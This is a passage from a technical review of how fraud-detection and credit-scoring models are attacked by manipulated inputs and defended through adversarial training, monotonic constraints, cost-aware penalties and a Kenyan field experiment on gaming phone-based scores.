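The defence appears to have almost no drawback for forests, but it was tested only against attacks with a budget of 0.00015, which would be a change of $1.50 on a feature scaled from $0 to $10,000. The ordinary models failed because so many payments lay right beside a threshold, and robust splits fix that weakness with little downside. The table doesn't show what happens when a fraudster halves the amount. It may also exaggerate the difference between ordinary and robust forests, because Gerlach and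 colleagues chose the budget to fool an ordinary forest about 10% of the time, yet the one in the table lost 87% of its correct answers.

The attack did much less damage on the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loans. The ordinary forest's accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.70 under attack, and the best robust method reached 0.72. Since 700 of the borrowers were good risks, a model that approved everyone would also score 0.70.

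### Changing payments rather than features

Robust splits assume that the attacker can shift each feature separately. In card fraud this is rarely true, because many features are aggregates over past payments, which Feedzai calls profiles. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the number of payments on a card in the past 24 hours. An attack on the finished features could overwrite that number, but a fraudster would have to change the timing of payments or use a different card, and either would alter other profiles too.

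Feedzai's method therefore alters the raw payment and then recalculates the features from it. Suppose a fraudster has spent $500 at noon and $300 at 1 p.m. on a stolen card, and now wants to spend $400 at 2 p.m.

| Change to the payment | Amount | Payments on card, past 24 hours | Total on card, past 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | 3 | $1,200 |
| Halve the amount | $200 | 3 | $1,000 |
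| Wait until 1:30 p.m. the next day | $400 | 1 | $400 |
| Switch to an unused card | $400 | 1 | $400 |

Some combinations of feature values can never occur, such as a count of three payments with a total equal to the latest payment alone. An attack on the features might still produce them, and training the model to resist them would be wasted effort.

Changes of amount or card are easy to carry through. The software adjusts a total by the difference, or resets the card's profiles to their starting values. Time shifts are expensive because the payment lands among different neighbours, and an exact answer means going back through the transaction history for every candidate change. Melo and colleagues use two approximations:

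- For profiles that cover many payments, such as a large online shop's sales over the past month, they tabulate the average value in each hour and look up the value at the new time. One payment more or less hardly changes it.
- For profiles that cover few payments, such as those of a single card, they train regression models in advance. These predict the new profiles from the original payment and the length of the shift. The training examples are payments moved by between a minute and a week in either direction, with the profiles recalculated exactly.

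The researchers dropped the profiles that the regression models predicted badly, after checking that the fraud model performed about as well without them. Even with these shortcuts, attacks that used time shifts took four times as long as those that didn't.

### A budget based on effort

After interviews with fraud experts, Melo and colleagues assigned a cost to each kind of change to a payment. The budget limits the total cost of the changes, not the distance between the true and altered payments.

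| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

An attacker with a budget of 30 cannot change cards, while a budget of 100 is enough to make all the changes at once. The researchers call the values illustrative, and some are odd. For example, the cost of a delay grows with the logarithm of its length in milliseconds, so waiting one minute costs about 9.8, more than half as much as waiting a week.

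The attack has access to the model's score for any payment, but not to the model's inner workings. Real fraudsters usually learn only whether a payment went through. At each step, the attack tries a range of values for every feature and keeps the change that lowers the score most. This greedy search beat random guessing at nearly every budget.

### The training loop

Training starts from an ordinary model built with LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, and then repeats four steps:

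1. Attack a sample of the fraudulent payments in the training data and leave the genuine ones alone.
2. Carry each change through to the profiles and keep the label "fraud".
3. Update the model with further rounds of boosting.
4. Attack every fraudulent payment in the validation data, and stop once the results level off.

In the tuning runs, attacking a larger share of the frauds improved robustness faster but hurt performance on clean data, and final robustness was about the same as with a smaller share. The researchers chose to attack 5% of the frauds.

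Chen and colleagues object to an earlier defence of this type because boosting adds trees without removing those built before the first attack, and these older trees may remain the model's weak point. Feedzai's procedure seems open to the same objection. Robust splits avoid the problem because they protect every tree from the start, but Melo and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

The data came from a payment processing network. The researchers kept every card with a fraudulent payment and 5% of the other cards, which gave about 180 million transactions. They used only the online payments, roughly 34 million, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The features included about 250 that Feedzai's experts had designed for a production system. The researchers trained the models on ten weeks of payments, validated them on the next four weeks and tested them on the last six.

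### What the percentages measure

Melo and colleagues report their results as a partial AUC. The ordinary AUC covers every cut-off, including ones that would block half of all genuine customers. A payment company can tolerate very few false alarms, so the partial AUC covers only cut-offs that flag at most 1% of genuine payments. When normalised, it equals the average share of frauds caught across that range. The undefended model scored 0.42, compared with 0.005 for random guessing. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 58% of the frauds.

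On payments without attacks, adversarial training lowered the partial AUC by 4% to 7%. If these are relative losses, as seems likely from the tuning figures, it fell from 0.42 to about 0.39 or 0.40. Models trained on the most aggressive attacks lost the most. The losses were also larger than in the tuning runs, where the chosen setting for a budget of 30 lost only about 1% on the validation weeks. On the later test weeks, every defended model lost at least 4%.

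Without adversarial training, moderate attacks cut the partial AUC, a measure of detection, by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced the model to random guessing. Adversarial training prevented drops of this size. The 30% fall can't be converted into money because partial AUC counts a $5 fraud and a $5,000 fraud equally.

The defence lowers the model's performance on clean data every day but helps only when fraudsters adapt to the model. In the best possible case, the defended model would do as well under moderate attack as without one. If the loss on clean data were 4%, the defence would then raise the average share of frauds caught only if more than 13% of frauds were disguised in this way. If the loss were 7%, the threshold would be 23%. Both thresholds would be lower against stronger attacks.

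### Attacks absent from training

The researchers tested models trained at one attack budget against attacks at other budgets, which included some manipulations absent from training. The model trained at a budget of 30, for example, was trained without card changes, which the larger test budgets allow. It did best against small attacks, while models trained with larger budgets withstood a wider range. Training at 65 worked about as well as training at 82, probably because both budgets permit the same kinds of change.

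All these attacks used the same list of changes and the same family of search methods, so the attacker adapted to the defended model's scores but not to the defence itself. The experiment did not test fraudsters who split one large purchase into several small ones, or who first build up an innocent-looking history on the card.

The approximated profiles may also have made the time-shift results look better than they should. A regression model can estimate that a card made 2.7 payments yesterday, a number that no genuine record contains. Because the researchers altered only frauds, the fraud model could learn to treat such values as a sign of fraud, much as the Twente models apparently learned to recognise altered loan records. The search would then avoid time shifts that would work for a real fraudster, whose payment counts would be whole numbers. The tests without time shifts are more reliable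 because they don't depend on these estimates.

### Later attacks on card-fraud models

Two papers from 2025 describe new attacks on card-fraud models, and neither tests a defence. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether records forged against one model also fool another, using a public set of 284,807 European card payments from 2013. Their FGSM attack lowered the share of frauds caught by a logistic regression from 92% to 56%, and 34 of the 36 successful forgeries also fooled a random forest trained on the same data.

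This fits the loan results, where forests that withstood direct search failed against records forged to fool neural networks. But the forgeries may not correspond to any possible payment. The publisher of the data had replaced nearly all the original features with anonymous mathematical combinations of them, and the attack shifted every one by 2.2 units. Feedzai's method is designed to exclude such changes. It is also odd that recall stopped falling at 56% however large the budget became, because a larger FGSM step always lowers a logistic regression's score further. Something in the set-up, perhaps a cap on feature values, must have limited the attack.

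*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) assumes a more realistic fraudster, who holds a limited number of cards and does not know the cardholder's history. Each attempt is a real fraud as well as a test of the system, and the fraudster may lose a card if it fails. The forged payment doesn't have to look natural to a person, because investigators see only the few payments that the system flags. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program's only feedback here is whether each payment went through.

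On simulated payments where the fraudster could neither see nor control the card and shop histories, attacks on a neural network succeeded on average 80% of the time over the first 300 attempts and 97% over 4,000. Against a random forest, the average rose only from 24% to 28% over the same numbers of attempts. The forest already missed 18% of ordinary simulated fraud, so the attack added little.

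Lunghi and colleagues' result shows that forests are hard to attack by trial and error, which is a narrower finding than their conclusion that forests are more robust. A forest's score changes in steps, so a yes-or-no answer gives the attacker little guidance. On the real 2013 payments, the attack's average success rate against the forest over 4,000 attempts was at least 64% in every setting and about 90% in most. The simulation favours the attacker in some ways, with instant feedback and unlimited attempts. The researchers are now studying models that rely mainly on features the fraudster cannot control or see.

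### From stolen cards to loans

Lenders could adopt attack propagation more easily than Feedzai did. Most features of a loan application, such as the debt-to-income ratio, come from that application alone, so the lender's own code can recalculate them exactly. This makes the simulated forgeries much more realistic. On Lending Club loans, Zeng and colleagues found that discarding impossible records after an attack left 3.7 usable forgeries on average. When they built the instalment formula and the limits on what a borrower can change into the attack, it produced 2,832. A lender could also borrow the idea of a price list, with a low price for rounding up one's income, a higher one for a forged payslip and a still higher one for an accomplice at a real employer.

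Altering only the bad records suits card fraud detection better than lending. A genuine cardholder has no reason to disguise a payment, and a payment with a stolen card is fraud whatever its amount. But many borrowers who exaggerate their income go on to repay, so a lender that altered only defaulters' records would risk leaking the outcome, as in the Twente experiment.

Card fraudsters can also try again within minutes, while a loan applicant gets few attempts and may wait days for each answer. Attacks that need hundreds of trials are therefore less of a threat to lenders, unless they come from brokers who submit many applications. Attacks prepared in advance on a substitute model matter relatively more, and Feedzai did not test those.

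Lenders take longer than payment companies to discover deception. Cardholders usually dispute a false charge within weeks, so a payment company soon notices that its model is failing and can retrain it on the new frauds. A loan may take a year or more to default, and by then the lender may have approved many more applications containing the same lie. A lender therefore has more reason to harden its model in advance, but will find it harder to check that the simulated lies resemble the real ones.

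Feedzai's 4% to 7% loss of performance on clean data doesn't predict the loss in credit scoring either. It applies to a system that flags at most one genuine payment in a hundred, whereas the undefended networks in TabularBench refused more than a third of good borrowers. Lenders can also build monotonic trees, in which a higher income, for example, can never raise the estimated risk. These trees suit payments less well, because neither a larger nor a smaller payment is always safer.

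## Limiting how a credit score responds to each feature

Monotonic constraints restrict how a model can respond to a feature, whereas adversarial training trains it on simulated false applications. A lender can also penalise sharp changes in the score in response to features that applicants can alter, or limit how much an applicant can gain from a given outlay. Researchers have measured how much some of these restrictions reduce performance on unmanipulated financial data, but they have seldom tested the restricted models against attacks.

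### Penalising the slope

Let s(x) be the log-odds of default that a model gives to record x. A gradient penalty adds the slopes of the score to the training objective:

average over all loans of [ L(f(x), y) + λ · Σ |∂s/∂xᵢ| ]

The sum runs over the mutable features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a logistic scorecard, the slopes are the weights, so the penalty in the earlier example is 2.5λ. In a neural network, the slopes differ from record to record, so training has to flatten the score around each past borrower.

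Another version penalises the slopes of the loss, which links it to adversarial training. A small change δ raises the loss by about Σ δᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ. An attacker who can move each feature by ε makes every term as large as possible, so in the worst case

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + ε · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

For the applicant with a 22% default probability who goes on to default, the loss slopes sum to 0.78 × 2.5 = 1.95. A budget of 0.1 should therefore raise the loss by 0.195, and the true rise is 0.200. Adversarial training of a linear model is exactly a penalty on weights, as shown earlier, but for a neural network the formula is only an approximation. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) uses a penalty of this kind in place of the adversarial loss. It sets the penalty's strength according to the expected attack size and describes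 the resulting bound as imprecise.

Training takes longer because the computer has to differentiate an expression that already contains a derivative. *ChainzRule* (2026) estimates that this takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network, which is still far less than 40 PGD steps per record. Its method penalises the slopes of each layer separately, but the tests it names use diabetes records, text and images rather than credit data.

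The score can be flat at an applicant's true record but steep nearby. Suppose the score hardly changes between incomes of $60,000 and $66,000, but the log-odds fall by 0.3 between $66,000 and $70,000. An applicant who earns $63,000 can then lower their log-odds by about 0.3 by declaring $70,000. The penalty counts the steep part only if past borrowers had incomes in that range. Flat slopes can also cause gradient masking, so a fair test of this defence also needs a gradient-free search. The method does not work for tree ensembles, which have no useful gradient.

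There is almost no evidence from lending. Baviskar lists gradient regularisation among lightweight defences for financial models but reports results only for training with added noise, which protected models less than PGD training did.

### What a monotonic constraint prevents

A monotonic constraint fixes the direction of a feature's effect. For income, it requires that

p(income + a, other features) ≤ p(income, other features)

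for every a > 0 and every combination of the other features, where p is the estimated probability of default. Libraries for boosted trees enforce the rule while they build each tree, by rejecting splits that would put the predictions in the wrong order and by limiting the values of later leaves.

Suppose past borrowers fall into four income bands of equal size. By chance, those in the $50,000 band defaulted more often than those in the band below. The unconstrained model reproduces this difference, while the monotonic model gives both bands their average default rate.

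| Declared income | Estimated risk, unconstrained | Estimated risk, monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000–39,999 | 26% | 26% |
| $40,000–49,999 | 19% | 21% |
| $50,000–59,999 | 23% | 21% |
| $60,000–69,999 | 17% | 17% |

With a cut-off of 20%, the unconstrained model refuses an applicant who earns $52,000. The applicant can get the loan by declaring $48,000 instead, a lie that no underwriter would look for. Under the constraint, this lie doesn't help because the estimate stays at 21%. But declaring $62,000 lowers the estimate to 17%, and either model then approves the loan.

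The constraint creates a new reason to lie. The unconstrained model assigned a 19% risk to an applicant who truthfully reported earning $45,000, which was low enough for approval. Under the monotonic model, the same applicant can get the loan only by overstating income.

A constraint on income can fail if the model also uses features that the lender calculates from income, so the lender has to check each of them. For example, a lower declared income raises the debt-to-income ratio, and a model with no constraint on that ratio might raise the score. The lender therefore has to constrain both income and the ratio.

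Monotonicity would have limited the shortcut that Niewzwaag and colleagues' models apparently learned. A model cannot treat a raised income as a sign of default if it is constrained so that higher income never raises the estimated risk.

Testing is also easier when raising each mutable feature can only move the score in one known direction. The worst lie within a per-feature budget then changes every mutable feature by the full amount allowed in the applicant's favour. A lender can find the exact worst case by scoring that one record, even for boosted trees, where searches often miss successful manipulations. If feature constraints rule that record out, the result is still an upper limit on the damage.

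### One-way attackers

Monotonicity is a complete defence against some attackers. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) considers attackers who can only increase a program's features, for example by adding harmless code, because removing code might break the malware. If a detector's malware score can never fall when a feature increases, these changes cannot help the malware evade detection.

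*More Is Never Less* (2026) confirms this experimentally on malware detectors. Its strongest attack evaded one non-monotonic detector 64.4% of the time and the others at least 95.7% of the time, but never evaded a monotonic one. However, monotonicity may make detection much worse on clean data, where the best monotonic detector had an F1 score of only 38.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

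Loan applicants, unlike these attackers, usually move features in the direction that the model rewards. A lender can change that by requiring proof of all declared income. Applicants can then still leave out a second job but cannot easily invent one. Verification blocks the lies that a monotonic model rewards, and the monotonicity constraint prevents the remaining lies from raising the score.

### What monotonic models cost

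*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared boosted trees with and without monotonic constraints on five public datasets, using three software libraries and tuning both versions in the same way. The table gives the average relative fall in AUC and rise in the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes.

| Dataset | Features constrained | Loss of AUC | Rise in Brier score |
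|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

On Lending Club, the constraints lower an AUC of about 0.7 by less than 0.001. This result is fairly reliable, because Koklev trained on loans issued up to 2015 and tested on some 225,000 issued in 2017 and 2018. The Polish data combine many constraints with only about 7,400 training records, and Koklev suggests that this combination makes the drop in AUC larger.

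Constraining a feature in the wrong direction does far more harm. When Koklev reversed the directions for XGBoost, AUC fell by 9.7% on Lending Club and by 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit. Koklev therefore recommends leaving features with an unclear direction, such as age, unconstrained. This makes sense for accuracy, but it leaves any such feature that applicants can change open to perverse manipulation.

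*Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, 2025) obtained a less favourable result on Lending Club data when it compared XGBoost with and without monotonic constraints. Its interest was in interpretability rather than manipulation. Two members of the team, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso (2025), put the loss of predictive accuracy "in the second decimal" in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, an article for IE University's magazine. If they mean AUC, the loss is around 0.01 or more, over ten times Koklev's figure. The two studies used different features and constraints, which may explain the gap.

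The constraints pulled individual risk estimates towards the average. Estimated risk fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid. The borrowers whose estimates rose included young people with higher incomes. Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit, but the article is more cautious, with a warning that the shifts may affect some groups more than others.

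De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso say that misclassifying a small percentage of loans can cause substantial losses, but they give no amount. At an unchanged cut-off, lower scores for defaulters mean more bad loans, and higher scores for safe borrowers mean lost business or more expensive credit.

Income, the loan term, the instalment and the bureau's credit score were among the most influential features in both versions of the model. This is good for interpretability, but it also means that an applicant can still get a better result from the constrained model by overstating income.

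Lenders that replace a scorecard with a monotonic model may still gain accuracy. In *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, Wang, Lesner and colleagues (2020) found that a monotonic XGBoost model at the software company Intuit beat a scorecard by 7% on the K-S statistic, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad loans.

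### Pricing each change

A monotonic constraint treats a free lie and an expensive forgery alike. A price list does not. If changing feature i costs cᵢ per unit and an attacker has B to spend, the most that the attacker can take off a scorecard's log-odds is

B × the largest value of |wᵢ| / cᵢ

The best plan is to spend the whole budget on the feature that changes the score most per dollar, whereas under a per-feature budget it is to shift every feature. The table adds invented prices to the earlier scorecard.

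| Mutable feature | Absolute weight | Price of a 0.1 shift | Fall in log-odds for $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | 0.8 | $50 | 0.080 |
| Declared income | 1.2 | $400 | 0.015 |
| Housing costs | 0.5 | $20 | 0.125 |

The applicant in that example needs to lower the score by about 0.12. Fifty dollars is enough if it is all spent on housing costs, the feature with the smallest weight. At these prices, the lender does better to cut the weight on housing costs to 0.4, whereas a penalty based on distance would lead it to worry most about income. After that cut, if the applicant's starting score stays the same, $50 lowers the score by at most 0.10, whichever feature the applicant spends it on.

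Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, extended this idea to neural networks and added the attacker's gain. Their cost of a manipulation is the sum of the prices of the individual changes:

c(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

A cost-bounded attacker accepts any successful forgery that costs no more than ε. A utility-bounded attacker looks at profit, which is the gain g from success minus the cost, and goes ahead only if

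g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

where τ is the smallest profit worth having. This amounts to giving every record its own budget, g(x) − τ. An applicant for $50,000 who wants to clear at least $10,000 will spend up to $40,000 on the forgery, while an applicant for $5,000 will not bother.

The defence is adversarial training with PGD, using a budget that limits the total cost of the attacker's changes instead of the distance from the original record. Raising a feature may cost more than lowering it. When an altered record exceeds the budget, the training algorithm replaces it with the nearest record within the budget.

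### The case for measuring profit

Kireev and colleagues object to using distance to measure changes to a record, for two reasons. First, distance has no clear meaning for much of the data in a table. For example, nobody can say whether replacing an Android phone with an iPhone is a smaller change than raising a payment from $200 to $201. Second, the size of the change doesn't matter, because a fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past the system has succeeded even if the amount in the true record was $200.

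They also argue that successful attacks differ in value. A defence that stops nine manipulated loans of $1,000 but misses one of $100,000 stops 90% of the attacks and still loses most of the money. Using the same budget for every applicant makes this outcome likely, because it protects small loans against forgeries that nobody would pay for and leaves large loans exposed to forgeries that are worth buying.

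The researchers tested the approach on three datasets, covering about 3,400 Twitter accounts (some of them bots), about 600,000 online card payments, and 300,000 loan applications to the lender Home Credit. They treated 28 of the 33 features in the loan data as changeable and priced changes to them as follows.

| Change to a Home Credit application | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| Email, weekday or hour of application | $0.10 |
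| Income | $1 for each extra $1 |
| Phone details | $10 |
| Car or property ownership, occupation, type of housing | $100 |
| Education, family status, children | $1,000 |
| External credit score | $10,000 for each halving of the gap to the maximum |

The last price is based on "piggybacking", in which someone with a good credit history lets another person share their account for a fee. If each arrangement halves the gap to the maximum of 1, a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as one from 0.9 to 0.95.

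Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on what the attacker has to pay, not exact prices. The listed price for income is too high to be a lower bound, because writing a higher figure on a form costs nothing and even a forged payslip costs much less than the false income it shows. A lender that trained on this list would leave its model too sensitive to overstated income, the most obvious lie for an applicant to tell.

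### What the priced defence achieved

To judge whether a defence is worthwhile, the researchers compared it with two extremes, an undefended model and one that ignores every mutable feature and so is immune to the attacks in the test.

| Model | Twitter accounts | Card payments | Loan applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| Mutable features removed | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
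| Random guessing | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

The figures are accuracies on clean data. On the Twitter data, dropping the mutable features barely lowers accuracy, so no more sophisticated defence is needed. On the loan data, it removes more than two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. A useful defence has to resist attack better than the undefended model and predict more accurately than the model without the mutable features.

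The attack searches for the changes that improve the score most per dollar, using only the model's scores. The researchers ran it against each defended model, so the changes it found were tailored to that model after training. On card payments, an attack on an undefended network succeeded in nearly every case at the largest budget and brought an average profit of $125. On loan applications, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000 because the researchers counted the whole loan as gain, which is appropriate for an applicant who never intends to repay. An applicant who plans to repay gains much less from approval and would pay much less for forgeries.

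The defence generally worked when it matched the attacker's aim. Models trained against a given budget lost little until the attacker spent more than that, but an attacker with $1,000 could still make a large profit against a model trained for $10. On card payments, attacks succeeded against a model trained for a given profit margin only when the attacker accepted a smaller one. On loans, training with a margin of 1 million cut the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. Under the formula, such training alters only applications for more than 1 million, so the protection must have spread to smaller loans.

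The results were more mixed when the defender had misjudged the attacker. On the loan data, cost-bounded training did little against profit-seeking attackers, and in one setting their profit rose after training. It helped on card payments, but with a $30 budget it reduced accuracy so much that removing the mutable features was better. Utility-bounded training improved robustness against both kinds of attacker. For the same accuracy, it consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit than cost-bounded training did, but neither method was clearly better against cost-bounded attackers.

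Profit-based training is therefore the safer choice for a lender that does not know its attackers' aims, provided that its estimates of what it costs to change each feature are roughly right. The experiment gave the attacker and the lender the same costs, so it did not test an attacker who could falsify a feature for less than the lender assumed. It also treated the features an attacker can change as independent, so attacks did not have to satisfy the arithmetic relationships between loan features that defeated many attacks in earlier sections.

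The main tests assume that the attacker cannot change the gain, but loan applicants choose how much to borrow. In an extra test on card payments, the researchers let the attacker raise the amount. Utility-bounded training still worked better than no defence, but stricter training no longer reliably made models more robust.

The training method needs a gradient, so it does not apply directly to boosted trees. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) get round this by training a network to represent categories such as occupation as numbers that resist manipulation, then passing those numbers to boosted trees or random forests. This makes the trees more robust without adversarially training them.

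A lender can measure how far people actually shift each feature instead of guessing how much effort the change takes. Researchers did this in a field experiment in Kenya.

### Penalties on internal representations

In research on neural networks, "feature space" often means the numbers that a network calculates in its hidden layers, not the columns of an application. A penalty can shape these too. A simple version adds

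μ · ‖h(x) − c_y‖²

to the loss, where h(x) is the network's internal representation of record x, c_y is the centre of the representations of records with outcome y, and μ sets the strength. Training then gathers defaulters around one point and good borrowers around another, so that a change to the input has to move a record further to change the decision. *Exploiting one class classification for increasing deep learning model robustness* (2023) belongs to this line of work, and notes that such penalties can be combined with adversarial training.

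This approach may work poorly for loans. Many borrowers default after losing a job or falling ill, though they had the same financial record as others who repaid. Training the network to separate the two groups could make it learn chance patterns in the training data.

*Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) applies this approach to fraud detection by adding two terms to its classification loss. One, with a weight of 0.1, trains the network to reconstruct hidden links between records. The other, with a weight of 0.05, penalises changes in the score when an attacker alters amounts, times or payment descriptions. Because the network trains on both terms and the classification loss together, how much of its robustness comes from the shaped representation cannot be determined from its overall performance. Measuring this would require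 attacking versions of the network with each term removed, and no such test on financial data appears to exist.

### The missing comparison with adversarial training

No published test on loan data appears to compare gradient penalties or monotonic constraints with adversarial training when the attacker knows which defence is in use.

Among the 2026 tests, the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues comes closest to testing such a limit. It covers card fraud and Lending Club loans, and compares adversarial training with an ensemble of different models and with clipping. Clipping moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. Adversarial training was the strongest of these defences when the attack respected constraints, and clipping was unreliable. Clipping limits how far a feature can move the score only at extreme values. The attack's budget was 0.1 standard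 deviations, or about $6,200 of income on Lending Club, while clipping begins about $185,000 above the average.

TabularBench gives some indirect evidence. Without adversarial training, RLN, which penalises individual weights, failed completely under attack, while STG, which can switch features off, was fairly robust. Both restrict the model in order to improve prediction, and neither distinguishes features that applicants can falsify from those they cannot. So RLN's failure does not show that a penalty aimed at mutable features would fail too.

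The missing experiment is a comparison of monotonic trees with adversarially trained trees, at cut-offs that refuse the same share of good borrowers. It would be easy to run, because Koklev's models need only ordinary computers and public data. If the score responds to every mutable feature in a fixed direction, finding the worst case within a per-feature budget takes only one extra prediction per applicant. Monotonic trees would probably do well against the small perverse changes that search algorithms exploit and poorly against a large overstatement of income.

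## A field experiment in Kenya on scores that people try to game

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a defence against people rather than attack algorithms. They paid smartphone owners in Nairobi according to a score based on how they used their phones, told some of them exactly how the score worked, and measured how much accuracy the score lost. The defence is a form of feature-space regularisation that puts less weight on behaviour that costs people little to change. These costs came from an experiment, whereas cost-aware training of neural networks uses assumed costs.

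### Loans scored from phone data

Digital lenders in Kenya make small loans through a phone app, often to people with little formal credit history. According to a 2018 estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. The lender's app records calls, texts, movements and social media use, and a model turns these data into a credit score. Earlier studies had found that phone data help predict repayment.

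Applicants can change nearly every input to such a score. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, worked out the pattern, taken $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they built an app that ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use. They recruited 1,557 adults, gave them a new "challenge" each week, and paid them by mobile money at the end of it. In the main challenges, the payment depended on how closely a person's phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner, up to a maximum of 1,000 shillings (about $10). Payouts averaged $3 to $4, not far below the typical digital loan of $4.80, which borrowers have to repay.

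### Choosing weights that anticipate the response

The theory behind the experiment comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which describes a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury designs a classifier, and the Contestant, who knows the classifier, can alter their data at a cost before being classified. The Jury wants to classify the Contestant correctly by their original data. Because the Contestant moves second, the Jury should choose the classifier that works best after the Contestant has responded, which may not be the one that best fits past data.

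This can be very hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, near-optimal algorithms for "separable" costs, where the cost of changing a record from x to x′ has the form max(0, a(x′) − b(x)). In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no fast algorithm can find even a local optimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves, unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same.

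Björkegren and colleagues keep the problem manageable with a linear score and quadratic costs. The score is α + Σwₖxₖ, where xₖ is the person's natural level of behaviour k. Changing that behaviour by δₖ costs the person ½cₖδₖ²/γ, where cₖ is the difficulty of changing the behaviour and γ is the person's skill at gaming. People go on changing each behaviour until the next unit would cost more than it earns, which happens at

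δₖ = γwₖ/cₖ

The designer then looks for the weights that minimise the average of

[ y − α − Σ wₖ(xₖ + γwₖ/cₖ) ]²

where y is the payment that the person ought to receive. Ordinary regression leaves out the term γwₖ/cₖ. With that term included, a larger weight changes the behaviour that the score will later measure, and the designer takes this into account.

If everyone were equally good at gaming, all scores would rise by the same amount, and the designer could correct them by lowering α. Differences in gaming ability, γ, make the scores less accurate, because a person with a high natural level and a person who is good at gaming can get the same score.

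### An example with two features

Suppose the right loan for an applicant, in dollars above or below the average, is 3 × texts + 2 × calls. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the mean and are independent. Half of the applicants never game the score (γ = 0) and the other half do (γ = 1). Texts are easy to change, with c = 0.5, and calls are hard to change, with c = 5.

With the ordinary weights of 3 and 2, a gamer raises texts by 3/0.5 = 6 standard deviations and calls by 2/5 = 0.4, which adds 3 × 6 + 2 × 0.4 = $18.80 to the loan. Cutting every loan by $9.40 would remove the average overpayment, but gamers would still get $9.40 too much and everyone else $9.40 too little.

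Once the designer has set α to correct the average, the mean squared error is

(3 − w₁)² + (2 − w₂)² + ¼(w₁²/0.5 + w₂²/5)²

The first two terms measure the information lost by moving away from the ordinary weights, and the third measures the error from gaming. The total is smallest at the weights in the second row of the table. The errors are root mean squared errors, a kind of average that counts large errors more heavily.

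| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Error if nobody games | Error if half do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.00 | 2.00 | $0 | $13.29 |
| Robust | 0.92 | 1.63 | $2.39 | $2.39 |

Texts predict better than calls but receive a smaller weight. The lasso would shrink both weights and drop calls first, because its penalty does not depend on how easily people can change each feature.

### Measuring the cost of each change

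To estimate the costs, the researchers first observed people in weeks when the payment did not depend on behaviour. They then randomly assigned each person a behaviour and a rate of pay. One challenge paid 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to a limit of 250. A few deducted money, for example 3 shillings for each call received during working hours. Because the rates were random, comparing behaviour across them shows how strongly people respond to the incentive.

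The estimated cost, in cents per action squared, was 0.035 for a text sent, 0.48 for a call made and 1.11 for a call received. By the formula above, a reward of one cent per action leads a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls. Complex measures, such as the average length of evening calls, were far harder to change. People who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming 9% easier. Over the whole sample, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

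Individual estimates were noisy. A simple regression estimated the response at 24.5 texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16. Some incentives also affected other behaviour. People rewarded for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The researchers could not measure most of these side effects precisely, so they left them out of the model.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, also tried a cheaper method. They asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to such payments. The costs implied by the answers correlated only 0.30 with the measured ones. Even so, in a simulation of the income score under gaming, the survey-based costs reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 achieved with measured costs. The survey-based costs made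 no practical difference to a score for intelligence. A lender may therefore not need precise cost estimates if it can recognise which behaviours are easy to change.

### Results with the rule secret and disclosed

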